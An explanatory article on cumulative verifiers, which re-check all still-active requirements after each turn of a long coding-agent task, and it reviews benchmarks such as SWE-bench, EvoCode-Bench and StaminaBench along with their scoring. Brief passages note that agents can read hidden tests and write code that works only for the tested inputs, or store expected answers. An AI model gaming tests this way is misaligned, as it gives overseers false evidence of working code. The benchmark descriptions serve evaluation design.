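# Cumulative verifiers: checking every still-active requirement after each turn of a long agent task

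## What a cumulative verifier is and which errors it can make

A cumulative verifier is a set of automatic tests for an AI agent that works through a series of requests. The tests run after the agent finishes each request and check everything the user still wants, including what they asked for in previous requests. They are meant to catch cases where the agent fulfills the newest request but breaks something it built earlier, which tests of the newest request alone would often miss.

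An AI agent here is a language model together with a harness, the software that connects the model to files, a shell (a window for typed commands) and other tools. A turn is a user's request and the work the agent does before it reports back; research papers also call it a round, step or stage. The agent starts each turn with the files it left at the end of the last one. These files are its persistent workspace, and they still contain any earlier mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because a computer can check a program by running it, and from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare agents.

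### Tests for old and new behaviour

A software test is a small program that runs a larger one on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Programmers keep their tests and run them again when they change something, which is called regression testing. A regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of automatic repair, describes a regression in a program that reads tagged text. A programmer changed the program so that it always put the names of closing tags into lower case, but opening tags could keep their capitals. The program then failed to match a closing tag FOO with its opening tag and misread the document's structure. In other cases the fault appears in code that nobody edited, so programmers cannot test only the part they changed.

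The most direct policy is to run every old test after every change. In their survey *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, Yoo and Harman (2012) call this "retest-all" and note that test suites grow with the software until running every test can take too many resources.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to language models. They collected 2,294 problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the change made by the project's developers served as the reference solution, a known correct implementation. They ran the project's tests before and after that change. Tests that failed before and passed after, called fail-to-pass tests, are used to check whether a model has done what was requested. Tests that passed both times, called pass-to-pass tests, are used to check that existing behaviour still works.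 A model's solution counts only if it passes both groups. The model never sees the tests, because an agent that could read them could write code that works only for the tested inputs.

Pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing behaviour still works, catch failures that look negligible in an average score. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 long programming tasks, each with a single request, and scored old and new behaviour separately. Every agent averaged above 98% on old behaviour, but only 70.0% to 88.3% of runs, depending on the agent, had no regressions. Even one regression matters to a user who relies on the broken function, and rare regressions can accumulate over many turns.

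A before-and-after comparison can also find tests that pass before the developers' change and fail after it. Jimenez and colleagues exclude these tests from the score because the reference solution fails them, and counting them would penalize a model for matching the developers. The rule is crude, since such a test might also reveal a mistake by the developers, but applying it doesn't require judging what anyone intended. It does require a finished reference solution, and it covers only one change, so a benchmark with ten turns would need a reference solution for each turn.

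### The older problem of obsolete tests

Retest-all works as long as the requirements don't change. When they do, some tests become what software engineers have long called obsolete. Leung and White (1989), in *Insights into regression testing*, sorted existing tests into three classes, which Yoo and Harman describe in their survey. Reusable tests run only code that the change left alone. Retestable tests run code that the change touched, so programmers must run them again. Obsolete tests are no longer useful, most plainly when the specification has changed and the answer they expect is no longer right.

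Leung and White also separated corrective regression testing, where the specification stays the same, from progressive regression testing, where it changes. According to Yoo and Harman, later research on selecting and reusing tests dealt largely with the corrective kind. Testing an agent whose user revises earlier requests is progressive, so builders of agent benchmarks face a problem that is well described but has few ready-made solutions.

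In *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Selection Techniques*, Graves, Harrold and colleagues (2001) define a test as obsolete for a new version of a program if and only if it specifies an input that is invalid for that version, or an invalid relation between input and output. They add that programmers must find the obsolete tests before they reuse any of the others, even if they mean to run the whole suite. Otherwise, programmers can't tell from a failed test alone whether the program is broken or the test is outdated.

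### The active set

A cumulative verifier therefore needs a list of what is in force after each turn. Let N(t) be the requirements that the request at turn t introduces, and S(t) the earlier requirements that it replaces or withdraws. The active set A(t) is then

A(t) = (A(t − 1) − S(t)) ∪ N(t), with A(0) empty.

A cumulative verifier covers A(t), which is the set of requirements active after the previous turn, minus those the new request supersedes, plus those it introduces, N(t). Per-turn tests cover only N(t). The plain union of all tests so far covers N(1) through N(t), with nothing removed.

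A to-do program shows the difference. At turn 1, the user asks for a basic list, and the benchmark's author writes three checks: the program keeps an item after the user closes and reopens it, lists the items, and orders the list by date. At turn 2, the user asks for priorities, and the author adds checks that the user can set a priority and that the program shows it. At turn 3, the user asks for the list to be ordered by priority instead of date, with ties in alphabetical order, and the author writes one check for the new order.

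| After turn | Per-turn tests | Union of all tests so far | Active set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 checks | 3 checks | 3 checks |
| 2 | 2 checks | 5 checks | 5 checks |
| 3 | 1 check | 6 checks, two of them in conflict | 5 checks |

Suppose at turn 3 the agent rewrites the code that holds the items and forgets to write them to disk. The new ordering check adds a few items and reads the list without closing the program, so it passes. The per-turn suite has no other check, so it reports success even though the to-do program now loses its items when it closes.

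The union contains the check for saving, but it also contains the check for date order. The date-order check adds "pay the rent", due on 1 May, and "call the doctor", due on 9 May, and requires the rent to come first. Neither item has a priority, so under the new rule they tie and the doctor comes first. No program that satisfies the third request can therefore pass all six checks. The active set drops the date-order check and keeps the other five, including the check for saving, which the forgetful program fails.

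If the user had said nothing about ties, instead of asking for alphabetical order, a program that sorted by priority and then by date would have passed all six checks. A program that broke ties some other way would have been equally correct but would have failed. An outdated check can therefore fail some correct programs and pass others, which makes it harder to notice than a check that fails all of them.

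A check can also go out of date while its requirement is still active. Suppose the check for listing items compares the screen, letter for letter, with an expected text. When the program begins to show priorities at turn 2, this check fails correct work, even though the program must still list items. *Regression Testing*, a textbook chapter, warns that even adding a field to the data may invalidate old tests. The check's author has to rewrite it, since deleting it would leave listing untested.

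### The two errors of maintenance

The maintainer of a cumulative verifier can keep a check too long or remove it too soon. A check for superseded behaviour fails correct work, making the agent look worse than it is. If the maintainer removes a check while its requirement is still active, the verifier misses regressions and the agent looks better than it is.

*Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice* (Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2017) examined how developers resolved test failures in 61 Java projects that ran their tests on a shared online service. Of the failures that did not come and go at random, 74% came from a real fault in the program and 26% from an incorrect or obsolete test. The 26% is an upper limit for obsolete tests, because it includes tests that were wrong from the start. The study also excluded the projects with the most and the fewest failures. Working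 developers maintained these tests and could investigate each failure and correct the test, but in a benchmark the failure usually goes straight into the agent's score.

The damage from a stale check depends on the scoring rule. Some benchmarks use fail-stop scoring, which ends a run at the first failed turn and gives all later turns zero. Under this rule, one stale check at turn 3 of a ten-turn task denies a correct agent credit for eight turns.

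There is evidence that language models can drop checks too soon when they rewrite tests. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) compared the tests that models wrote for a program before and after it was changed. When the program's function changed, the models produced 9.7 new tests on average and discarded 8.8 that had been valid before. The study treated two tests as the same if they ran the same lines of code, so some of the discarded tests may have covered behaviour that no longer existed, and others may have survived in another form. More worryingly, the new suites always covered less of the code than the old ones even when the edits left the program's behaviour unchanged and no test should have gone out of date. Anyone who has a model regenerate a test suite after each turn needs a way to make sure that the new suite still checks the old requirements.

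Maintainers may also leave out old tests on purpose to save time. In the failed test runs that Labuschagne and colleagues examined, only 0.38% of test executions failed, so a maintainer with perfect foresight could have skipped more than 99% of them. Graves and colleagues describe "safe" selection methods, which under stated conditions keep every old test that could reveal a fault in the new version. They report that one such method discarded 45% of the tests on average for small programs and 95% for a system of 50,000 lines. Another had to keep every test for 80% of the versions of the program its inventors tried it on. Most selection methods are not safe in this sense and can discard a test that would have failed.

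The usual safeguard, a reference solution, is much better at exposing stale checks than missing ones. If the reference solution fails a check, either the check is stale, which is more likely, or the reference is faulty. But a correct program passes any subset of a correct suite, so running it will never show that a check is missing. To find missing checks, the author has to go through the active requirements one at a time and identify which check covers each, or run a deliberately broken program and see whether any check fails. A reference solution can also miss a stale check. In the version of the to-do example with no rule for ties, a reference solution that happened to break ties by date would have passed the old date check and hidden the problem.

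### Verifying only the current turn

Some multi-turn verifiers do not re-check old requirements. *ARE* (2025), from Meta's Superintelligence Labs, presents a platform where agents operate a simulated phone with email, chats, a calendar and other apps. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to ask his mother for the family's streaming password. In the next turn, he tells it to forward the password to his father once it arrives. A human annotator lists the actions that solve each turn. At the end of a turn, the verifier compares the agent's "write" actions (those that change something, such as sending a message) with the annotator's list. It first compares how often the agent used each tool, then matches the actions one by one for content, order and, where it matters, timing. By default, the next turn starts only if this one passed.

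The verifier checks each turn separately and does not recheck what earlier turns achieved. The risk of this is limited on the phone, because earlier work should survive if every turn makes the right changes and no others. For example, if an agent books a meeting at turn 1 and deletes it by mistake at turn 2, turn 2 fails because the deletion is an extra write action. The verifier's verdict matched the human label in 98% of 450 hand-labelled runs.

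But the argument depends on each task having a single set of write actions that solves it, a condition the platform's designers build into the scenarios. Programming tasks do not meet this condition. Too many different edits can sort a to-do list by priority for an annotator to list all the permitted ones, and an edit that looks reasonable can break the code that saves items in another file. A verifier that cannot compare actions has to test results instead, and testing the current turn's results does not check those of earlier turns.

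### From one change to many turns

The starting point for coding agents was SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests, which check existing functionality and have a median of 51 per problem. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) raised the number to a mean of 793. Each of its 48 tasks asks for all the changes between two releases of a real project, and breaking a single pass-to-pass test sets the score to zero. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the problems in a curated part of SWE-bench and 22.9% of the SWE-EVO tasks. The drop reflects more than regressions, because the SWE-EVO tasks are also far larger, with reference solutions that edit 21 files on average, compared with 1.7 in SWE-bench. As in SWE-bench, the agent gets one specification and one check at the end.

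Benchmarks that divide the work into several turns already existed by 2025, and many more followed in 2026. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a later stage of a task shares 54.3% of its changed files, on average, with the stages before it. Several of these benchmarks only allow additions. SlopCodeBench extends a program step by step, and *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) requires the reference solution at every stage to pass all earlier checks. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark of website building, every check that an agent passes becomes a "standing obligation", which the harness tests again after each later edit. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), from November, later requests likewise extend the task and never replace behaviour that the user had accepted. No requirement is ever superseded in these additions-only benchmarks, so in the notation above S(t) is always empty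 and the union equals the active set. They therefore never test what an agent does when its user changes their mind. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) put corrections and conflicts into every task in *EVOCODE-BENCH* and kept the checks up to date.

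## EvoCode-Bench: tests rewritten by hand at every turn

Shen and colleagues released EvoCode-Bench in May 2026. Engineers wrote a complete test script for every turn of every task, covering whatever the user still wants at that point. When a request supersedes an earlier requirement, the next script replaces the assertions that checked for the old behaviour with new ones. An assertion is a single condition inside a test, such as "the output file has ten rows". The benchmark has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 turns each, 227 turns in all.

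### How a task runs

Each task runs in one container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed programs. The container and the agent's session both last for the whole task, so the model keeps its code and its conversation from turn to turn. All the agents use the same plain harness, Terminus-2, which gives the model a shell and lets it decide how to work. When the agent reports that it has finished, the evaluation software runs that turn's test script, and one failed assertion fails the turn. According to *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, a July 2026 article about the released tasks, the software then removes the script so the agent can't read the tests while it works on the next request.

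Shen and colleagues label each turn as an extension, a correction or a conflict, and a turn can have more than one label. An extension adds something without changing existing behaviour, a correction adjusts existing behaviour, and a conflict overturns one of the program's core assumptions. On correction and conflict turns, S(t), the set of superseded requirements, is not empty, so someone has to edit the old checks.

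The user's request doesn't always include all the requirements. In 16 of the tasks, the user starts with a detailed request and follows it with terse ones, so the agent has to work out the rest from the conversation and the code. In six tasks, the user spells out the wanted behaviour at every turn. In the other four, the requirements are in a project document, and the user may say only that the document has changed.

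The scripts test only behaviour. They run the program, feed it inputs and compare the outputs, without checking function names or file layout. By the eighth turn, two correct agents may have written very different programs, and a test that relied on the reference solution's internal structure would fail one of them. The test author may therefore assume only that the program at the start of a turn passed the previous turn's tests. The reference solution is also built up turn by turn, with the evaluation software applying each turn's small set of changes in order.

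One task asks for a program that builds software from many parts. At turn 1, the user wants the program to carry on with unrelated parts when one part fails. At turn 5, the user wants it to stop at the first failure unless the `--keep-going` option restores the old behaviour. The article reports that the suite adapts the old checks for failure handling and keeps the others. Deleting the old check for carrying on would be a mistake, because the user still wants that behaviour when the option is on. The test author has to add the option to that check and write a new one for stopping by default.

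### A data pipeline over fifteen turns

The longest example that Shen and colleagues describe is a program called dpipe. It reads tables from text files, checks and transforms them, and must produce exactly the same output every time it runs on the same input. Much of the task concerns checksums, also called hashes. A checksum is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and recalculating it can reveal whether the data has changed. SHA-256, BLAKE2b and MD5 are three ways to calculate one.

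The table lists the seven turns that Shen and colleagues summarize. The last column gives the inferred effect of each request on the existing checks.

| Turn | What the user asks for | Effect on earlier checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read, validate and transform tables, with identical output on every run | None |
| 3 | Correct two calculations (filling gaps and rescaling numbers); add data profiles and a `drift` command | Checks of those calculations need new expected values |
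| 5 | Replace SHA-256 checksums in separate files with BLAKE2b checksums in a manifest; add a record of where data came from | Checks for the separate files must go |
| 7 | Stop counting a scan of a folder as a source of data; add operations on dates and times | Checks of the source record change |
| 10 | Replace the manifest field `blake2b` with two fields, `checksum` and `algorithm`; add a command that compares manifests | Checks that read the old field must read the new ones |
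| 12 | Correct the default method of rescaling; add rounding | The check of the default changes |
| 15 | Change the hashes of table rows in snapshots from MD5 to SHA-256; add a way to tag rows | Checks of row hashes change |

Up to turn 4, dpipe writes each checksum to a sidecar file, a small file next to the data it describes. From turn 5, it must write the checksums to the manifest, a single list of the files it has handled. The sidecar requirement moves into S(5), and the manifest requirement enters the active set through N(5), the set of new requirements. At turn 10, the manifest must still hold a checksum for each file, and only the field name changes. A maintainer who deleted the turn-5 check because it contains `blake2b` would leave the checksums untested.

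After turn 15, the suite must still check that dpipe gives identical output on every run, validates its tables and calculates with the corrected formulas. It must also keep checking the manifest, the source record, the audit log and the commands added so far. It must drop every check that requires sidecar files, a `blake2b` field, MD5 row hashes, folder scans among the data sources, or the old rescaling default.

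When a requirement is superseded, its check sometimes has to be reversed, not just dropped. Shen and colleagues count it as a failure if the program still writes the sidecar files or keeps the obsolete field, so a check that once required a sidecar file can be replaced by one that requires there be none. A reversed check can also become wrong later if it is too broad. SHA-256 is abandoned for files at turn 5 but required for rows at turn 15, so a check that rejected SHA-256 anywhere in dpipe's output would be right for ten turns and wrong from turn 15.

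The request at turn 15 is short, and an agent could treat it as a small edit. A run reaches this turn only after passing the full suite at turn 14, so if an unchanged old check now fails, the latest edit caused it. For example, an agent looking for existing SHA-256 code might reuse the old sidecar routine and bring back the sidecar files. That program would still pass a test that checked only row hashes and tags.

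### The cost of upkeep

Of the 227 turns, 110 contain a correction or a conflict. At each of these, an engineer has to find the assertions in the test suite that the new request has made wrong. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* reports that the suite grows from about 900 lines of code at turn 1 to nearly 4,000 by turn 5.

Engineers wrote the requests, reference solutions, tests and containers, using language models to draft task ideas. Two independent reviewers then compared each task's requests, tests and solutions to check whether a competent program unlike the reference could pass, whether each assertion follows from a current requirement, and whether later turns preserve everything that no request has explicitly superseded. The reference solution then had to pass the suite at every turn. In a final review, the reviewers again traced each assertion to a current requirement and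 looked for shortcuts, such as a program that stores the expected answers or satisfies the newest request while breaking older ones. Shen and colleagues removed any task they could not fix. They say the benchmark has only 26 tasks mainly because of this manual work and the cost of running many agents.

Tracing assertions to requirements can expose stale checks but not missing ones. The reviewers also looked for faulty programs that might pass, but Shen and colleagues don't describe running deliberately broken programs against the suites. They also don't report how many stale or missing checks the reviews found, how many tasks they removed, or how many hours the work took. The procedure is more thorough than a reference run alone, but the finished suites have no measured error rate.

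### Two scores

Shen and colleagues score each agent in two ways. MT@4 measures how far an agent gets when it builds on its own work. The agent attempts each task four times from the beginning, with fail-stop scoring, so a run ends at its first failed turn. Let r(k, a, t) be 1 if attempt a at task k passes turn t, and 0 otherwise. With K tasks, and L(k) turns in task k,

MT@4 = (1/K) Σₖ [ (1/L(k)) Σₜ maxₐ r(k, a, t) ].

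The maximum gives credit for a turn if any of the four attempts passed it. Since an attempt can't skip a turn, a task's score is the fraction of its turns passed by the attempt that got furthest. If the four attempts at a ten-turn task pass 0, 2, 3 and 5 turns, the task scores 5/10. MT@4 is the average of these fractions over all tasks, which Shen and colleagues report out of 100.

SR, the single-round score, measures how an agent does when someone else has done the earlier work correctly. For each turn, the evaluation software applies the reference solution for all the turns before it and then gives the agent one attempt. With q(k, t) equal to 1 if that attempt passes,

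SR = Σₖ Σₜ q(k, t) / Σₖ L(k).

SR is the share of the 227 turns that the agent passes. It weights every turn equally, while MT@4 weights every task equally, so in MT@4 a turn of a 5-turn task counts three times as much as a turn of a 15-turn task. If a benchmark had just those two tasks, an agent that completed the short one and failed the first turn of the long one would score 50 with tasks weighted equally and 25 with turns weighted equally.

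The two scores therefore differ in more than whose code the agent starts from. MT@4 allows four attempts and SR allows one. The scores also weight the work differently, and an agent that fails a turn is kept from trying later ones only under MT@4.

### Results from spring 2026

Shen and colleagues tested 13 models. The table gives the five with the highest MT@4 and the one with the lowest. The last column counts the tasks that an agent carried through to the final turn in at least one of its four attempts.

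| Model | MT@4 | SR | Tasks completed, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.9 | 59.0 | 6 |
| Doubao 2.0 | 1.9 | 23.8 | 0 |

These were leading models in the spring of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of the year. In November, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) were already testing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

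Opus 4.6 has the best SR but only the third-best MT@4, and Shen and colleagues point to this as a sign that the two scores measure different abilities. The change in ranking rests on little data. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.7 by about five of 227 turns on SR and trails it by 10 points on MT@4, where one task is worth almost 4 points. The 1.6-point gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on MT@4 is less than half a task.

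For 12 of the 13 models, SR is higher than MT@4, by 22 to 40 points. The exception is MiMo-V2.5-Pro, with an SR of 7.9 and an MT@4 of 17.3. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the model's many failures at turn 1 when it works from scratch. But those failures should have lowered its MT@4, and they can't explain why its SR is far below that of models with much lower MT@4 scores. A technical fault in its SR runs seems at least as likely.

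The share of agent-task pairs that pass a turn falls quickly, from 46.7% at turn 1 to 26.9% at turn 3, 21.3% at turn 5 and 15.8% at turn 8, averaged over all 13 models and taking the best of four attempts. It is 7.7% at turn 10, but only five tasks are that long. The figures for the last few turns are unreliable. The rate rises from 9.6% at turn 13 to 11.5% at turn 14 with the same two tasks listed for both, which is impossible under fail-stop scoring because a run must pass turn 13 before it can pass turn 14.

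Taking the best of four attempts also makes the agents look more consistent than they are. At turn 1, all four attempts passed in 31.4% of the pairs. By turn 3, this had fallen to 7.7%, while at least one attempt passed in 26.9%. A user who runs the agent once would see results closer to those of a single attempt than to the best of four.

The multi-turn runs used 24.4 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. The models wrote only 333 million and read the rest, probably because an agent rereads much of a long session each time it acts. This averages about 18 million tokens for each of the 1,352 planned attempts (13 models, 26 tasks, four attempts each). The total excludes the SR runs.

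### How the agents failed

When an agent failed a turn, a language model read the requests, the test output and parts of the tests and reference solution, and chose a label for the main cause. Shen and colleagues then checked the labels by hand. One label, "stale superseded behaviour", means that the agent's program still shows behaviour that a later request replaced. In dpipe, it would apply to a program that still writes the `blake2b` field after turn 10. A verifier has the same fault if it contains a stale check, which still requires the replaced behaviour.

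The mix of causes depends on the kind of turn. A dash means that Shen and colleagues give no figure.

| Main cause of failure | Extension turns | Correction turns | Conflict turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed active requirement | 90.1% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| Regression | 2.4% | 11.2% | 6.4% |
| Stale superseded behaviour | – | – | 14.9% |
| Environment or tools | 6.5% | – | 6.4% |

Most failures are unmet requirements, even on conflict turns. Stale behaviour accounts for 14.9% of failures on those turns, but this could be just seven programs, since the four percentages for conflict turns correspond exactly to 34, 3, 7 and 3 failures out of 47.

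*Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* nevertheless concludes that regressions are the real bottleneck and that agents rarely fail because they can't build a feature, but the labels show nearly the reverse. The article cites a regression share of 35% for the strongest models at turn 2, which is only 6 of 17 failures. It also says stale behaviour makes up 28.6% of failures among middle-ranked models. That can't be a share of the main causes of all their failures, because Shen and colleagues attribute 87% to 90% of failures in every group to missed requirements.

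The labels may still hide some regressions. Shen and colleagues define a missed active requirement to include behaviour that is "newly required or still required". But a run reaches turn t only if it passed everything at turn t − 1, so if an unchanged old assertion fails at turn t, that is a regression. The test logs could be used to separate regressions from missed new requirements without a language model's judgment, by counting the failed turns on which only old assertions failed. That count would show directly how many failures the cumulative suite catches that a per-turn test would miss, but Shen and colleagues don't report it.

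It is also unclear whether a changed requirement is harder for an agent than an added one. In turns 1 to 3, agents passed 43.2% of extension turns, 31.9% of correction turns and 25.0% of conflict turns. Shen and colleagues regard this as their cleanest comparison because the turns are close together. But a first turn has no earlier requirement to change, so almost all first turns should be extensions. First turns also have the highest pass rate, which would raise the extension average. In turns 4 to 6, which include no first turns, the rates are nearly equal, at 23.9% for extensions, 24.3% for corrections and 24.5% for conflicts.

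Agents averaged an MT@4 of 50.1 on the four tasks that keep the requirements in a project document, against about 21 on the others. The task authors supplied those documents, so the article is wrong to say that agents which kept a requirements document more than doubled their success. Shen and colleagues also warn that four tasks are too few to show a cause. A written list of current requirements could plausibly help an agent track which ones still apply, as the test authors have to do, but nobody ran the same tasks with and without the document.

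### Stopping at the first failure

Shen and colleagues chose fail-stop scoring because they want to measure whether an agent can keep a program working. After a failed turn, the agent has to repair the program as well as handle the next request. If the program no longer starts, every later test fails, however the agent handles the new request. Fail-stop scoring identifies the first turn at which the program stopped meeting the active requirements, so an investigator can compare the files just before and just after that turn.

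EvoCode-Bench considers two alternatives to fail-stop scoring. Letting the agent continue with its broken program would yield more data but mix the ability to preserve a program with the ability to repair one. Installing the reference solution after each failure would keep later turns fair but inflate the agent's score, because the agent would be building on work it had not done. EvoCode-Bench uses the reference state only for SR, and it acknowledges that fail-stop scoring may underrate agents that are good at recovering.

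Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) object in *EvoWeb* that ending a run at the first failed turn assumes a user who gives up immediately, while continuing regardless assumes one who never gives up. In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a run also ends at a failed turn, but the agent can first see test results and try again. Cuadron and Gupta let the agent continue after a failure without telling it about the mistake, because a test that stops at the first failure can only examine work on verified code.

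Fail-stop scoring also means that much of what makes EvoCode-Bench unusual goes unused. In 53% of the agent-task pairs, none of the four attempts passed turn 1, so the agent never reached a changed requirement in its multi-turn runs. MT@4 therefore cannot show how agents handle superseded behaviour in those pairs. The suites for the last turns of a long task, which contain the most accumulated checks, run least often. SR does present every correction and conflict to every agent, but only from a workspace where the reference solution has handled all earlier changes correctly.

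### Are most failed turns solvable from the reference state?

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the difference between SR and MT@4 to the state of the agent's own workspace. They report as evidence that the same model can solve 57.0% of the turns that failed in multi-turn runs (12,111 of 21,234) when it starts from the reference state. The share rises from 15.0% at turn 1 to 59.0% at turn 7 and exceeds 80% beyond turn 12. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* repeats the 57% figure and describes these as turns that models "solve easily from a clean state".

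The published counts suggest another explanation. What follows is an inference from those counts, and Shen and colleagues do not draw it themselves.

Fail-stop scoring ends a run at the first turn the agent fails and gives every later turn a zero, so each run can include only one failed turn that the agent attempted. Shen and colleagues logged 3,657 records of multi-turn runs. Their breakdown of where runs first failed covers 3,342 failing runs, but they count 21,234 failed turns. If the counts describe the same runs, the agent never attempted about 84% of those failed turns.

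The counts for individual turns suggest the same thing. In the 57% calculation, the number of failed turns rises from 886 at turn 1 to 1,957 at turn 3 and 2,931 at turn 7, although fewer runs reach each later turn. Shen and colleagues separately compare how much text agents write when they pass and when they fail, counting only turns that took place. That comparison includes 723 failures and 2,760 passes at turn 1, but 54 failures and 699 passes at turn 6. Among runs that reached the turn, the failure rate therefore fell from 21% (723 of 3,483) at turn 1 to 7% (54 of 753) at turn 6.

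Weak agents and hard tasks drop out early, so the runs that reach turn 6 come mostly from strong agents on tasks that suit them. This selection makes the late failure rate look low, so its fall doesn't mean that turn 6 is easier or that agents improve with practice. Filling in zeros for the runs that have ended makes the rate look high instead.

The 21% is too low as an estimate for fresh attempts. The logs include fragments of runs that the evaluation software resumed after an interruption, so they contain far more records than the 1,352 planned attempts. Successful early turns seem to appear in several records. In these records, 79% of runs pass turn 1, but only 46.7% of agent-task pairs pass it even when the best of four attempts is counted.

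The published pass rates avoid that problem because they count each of the 338 model-task pairs (13 models and 26 tasks) once. All 26 tasks have at least five turns, so the rates cover the same pairs through turn 5. Converting the percentages to whole numbers of pairs gives the following.

| Turn | Pairs in which an attempt reached this turn | Pairs in which no attempt passed it | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
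| 1 | 338 | 180 | 53% |
| 2 | 158 | 35 | 22% |
| 3 | 123 | 32 | 26% |
| 4 | 91 | 14 | 15% |
| 5 | 77 | 5 | 6% |

By this count too, the failure rate falls among the pairs still running. Of the 266 pairs that had ended by turn 5, only 5 ended at that turn.

If most of the 21,234 failed turns never took place, the 57% is weak evidence about damaged workspaces. For a turn that the agent never attempted, "solvable from the reference state" means only that the agent passed it in the SR test. The average SR of the 13 models is 51%, so turns picked without regard to the multi-turn runs would give a share not far from 57%. Only the turn 1 figure is free of this distortion, since every run attempts turn 1. But no turn comes before it, so the reference state and the agent's own starting state are the same, and the 15.0% measures only how often another attempt from the same starting point succeeds.

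The gap between SR and MT@4 has a similar weakness, because it could arise even if an agent's own code were as good a starting point as the reference solution. Suppose an agent has a 76.7% chance of passing each turn, which is Opus 4.7's SR, whichever code it starts from. On a nine-turn task, about the average length, a single run would pass 33% of the turns on average, because it must pass each turn to reach the next. The best of four runs would pass 69% if the runs succeeded and failed independently, and 33% if all four always failed at the same turn. Opus 4.7's MT@4 of 54.0, 23 points below its SR, lies between these values. Under the same assumption, MT@4 would fall from turn to turn while SR stayed level, and SR does stay between 52% and 57% from turn 3 to turn 8.

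None of this rules out harm from an agent's own code. A fair test would take only the turns after turn 1 that agents failed, check how often the same model passes those turns from the reference state, and allow for the successes that a second attempt would bring anyway. Others could run this test, because the evaluation package released by Shen and colleagues contains the result of every attempt at every turn.

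Cuadron and Gupta made a more direct comparison on a different set of tasks. They gave each model the same next request on its own code and on human developers' code, both of which had passed all their tests. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged 1 percentage point lower on the model's own code, and the largest drop was 3.6 points. In EvoCode-Bench's multi-turn runs, every turn after the first also starts from code that has passed all its tests. If the result carries over to tasks with changing requirements, the agent's own workspace explains much less of the gap than the 57% suggests.

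## StaminaBench: tests generated anew from the current specification

In EvoCode-Bench, engineers had to find every old assertion that a new request had made wrong. StaminaBench, which Sobal and colleagues at Amazon Web Services released in June 2026, makes this unnecessary. It keeps a machine-readable specification of the program, applies each change to that specification, and regenerates the whole test suite from the result. The new suite should therefore not test for requirements that have been removed from the specification.

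The agent has to build and maintain a REST API server. This is a program that stores records, such as customers or orders, and lets other programs create, read, change and delete them over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Each kind of record is called an entity, and each piece of information in a record is called a field. Each entity has its own address, called an endpoint. The server answers every request with a numerical status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for something that doesn't exist.

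### Two systems side by side

Sobal and colleagues describe the benchmark as a reference system and an agent system that has to keep up with it. The state of the reference system is the current specification. If s(t) is the specification after turn t and a(t) is the change requested at that turn, then

s(t) = τ(s(t − 1), a(t)),

where τ, the transition function, is ordinary Python code. The specification s(t) does the work of the active set A(t), and τ removes superseded requirements and adds new ones in a single step. The agent never sees s(t) directly after the start. It gets a description of each change and has to work out the rest.

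A run proceeds as follows.

1. The benchmark draws a starting specification, usually with two or three entities of four or five fields each. The agent reads it as a text file, along with a README file of general rules, and writes the server. This is turn 0.
2. A sampler picks five changes that are valid for the current specification. It can't rename a field that doesn't exist, for example.
3. The transition function applies the changes to the specification.
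4. The software describes the changes to the agent in English, as one request.
5. The agent edits its server and reports that it has finished. The benchmark starts the server and runs the newly generated suite over HTTP.
6. If any test fails, the agent may get feedback and try again, up to R times. The full suite runs after each attempt.
7. If the server still fails, the run ends. Otherwise the benchmark returns to step 2, until the agent has completed 100 change turns.

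The score is the number of turns passed, including turn 0, so the maximum is 101. The suite starts with 20 to 30 tests and grows to more than 100 by turn 20 to 30, when the server may have ten or more entities. The starting specification stays in a workspace file that the agent is not allowed to edit, so an agent that rereads the file at turn 30 sees the requirements as they were at turn 0.

The sampler can work with or without a language model, and ordinary code writes the tests in both cases. In the main experiments, software chose the type of each change and a language model filled in the details, so that a scenario would resemble a real project. Without the language model, the sampler produces field names like `active_first_secondary`. Scores under the two versions did not differ significantly for six of the seven models tested.

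### One rename and one deletion

One published scenario concerns a coffee roaster whose server stores two entities, CoffeeBatch and Subscription. Every batch has a required `weight_kg` field. In the first change request, the agent must rename this field to `batch_weight_kg` and raise the maximum length of a batch's country of origin from 50 characters to 75. The other three changes add two fields and a count of all batches.

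The rename changes one name in the specification but affects most tests of batches, because they must first create a batch, and a valid request to do so must include the weight. After the rename, a correct server should refuse the old requests because they lack a required field. An engineer maintaining the suite by hand would have to correct each request, while the generator reads the new name from the specification. If the server also had an endpoint for the average weight, its address would change too, since such addresses contain the field's name.

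The new length limit would be easier to overlook in a hand-written suite, because it doesn't rename anything. A check that expects an error for a 60-character country name is correct at turn 0 but wrong at turn 1, when the limit rises to 75. A generator that reads the limit from the specification will test against the new value.

Suppose a later request deletes Subscription. The transition function removes the entity and everything that depends on it, including an endpoint that totals customers' spending. It would also remove any field in another entity that pointed to a subscription. The next suite has no tests for creating or reading subscriptions.

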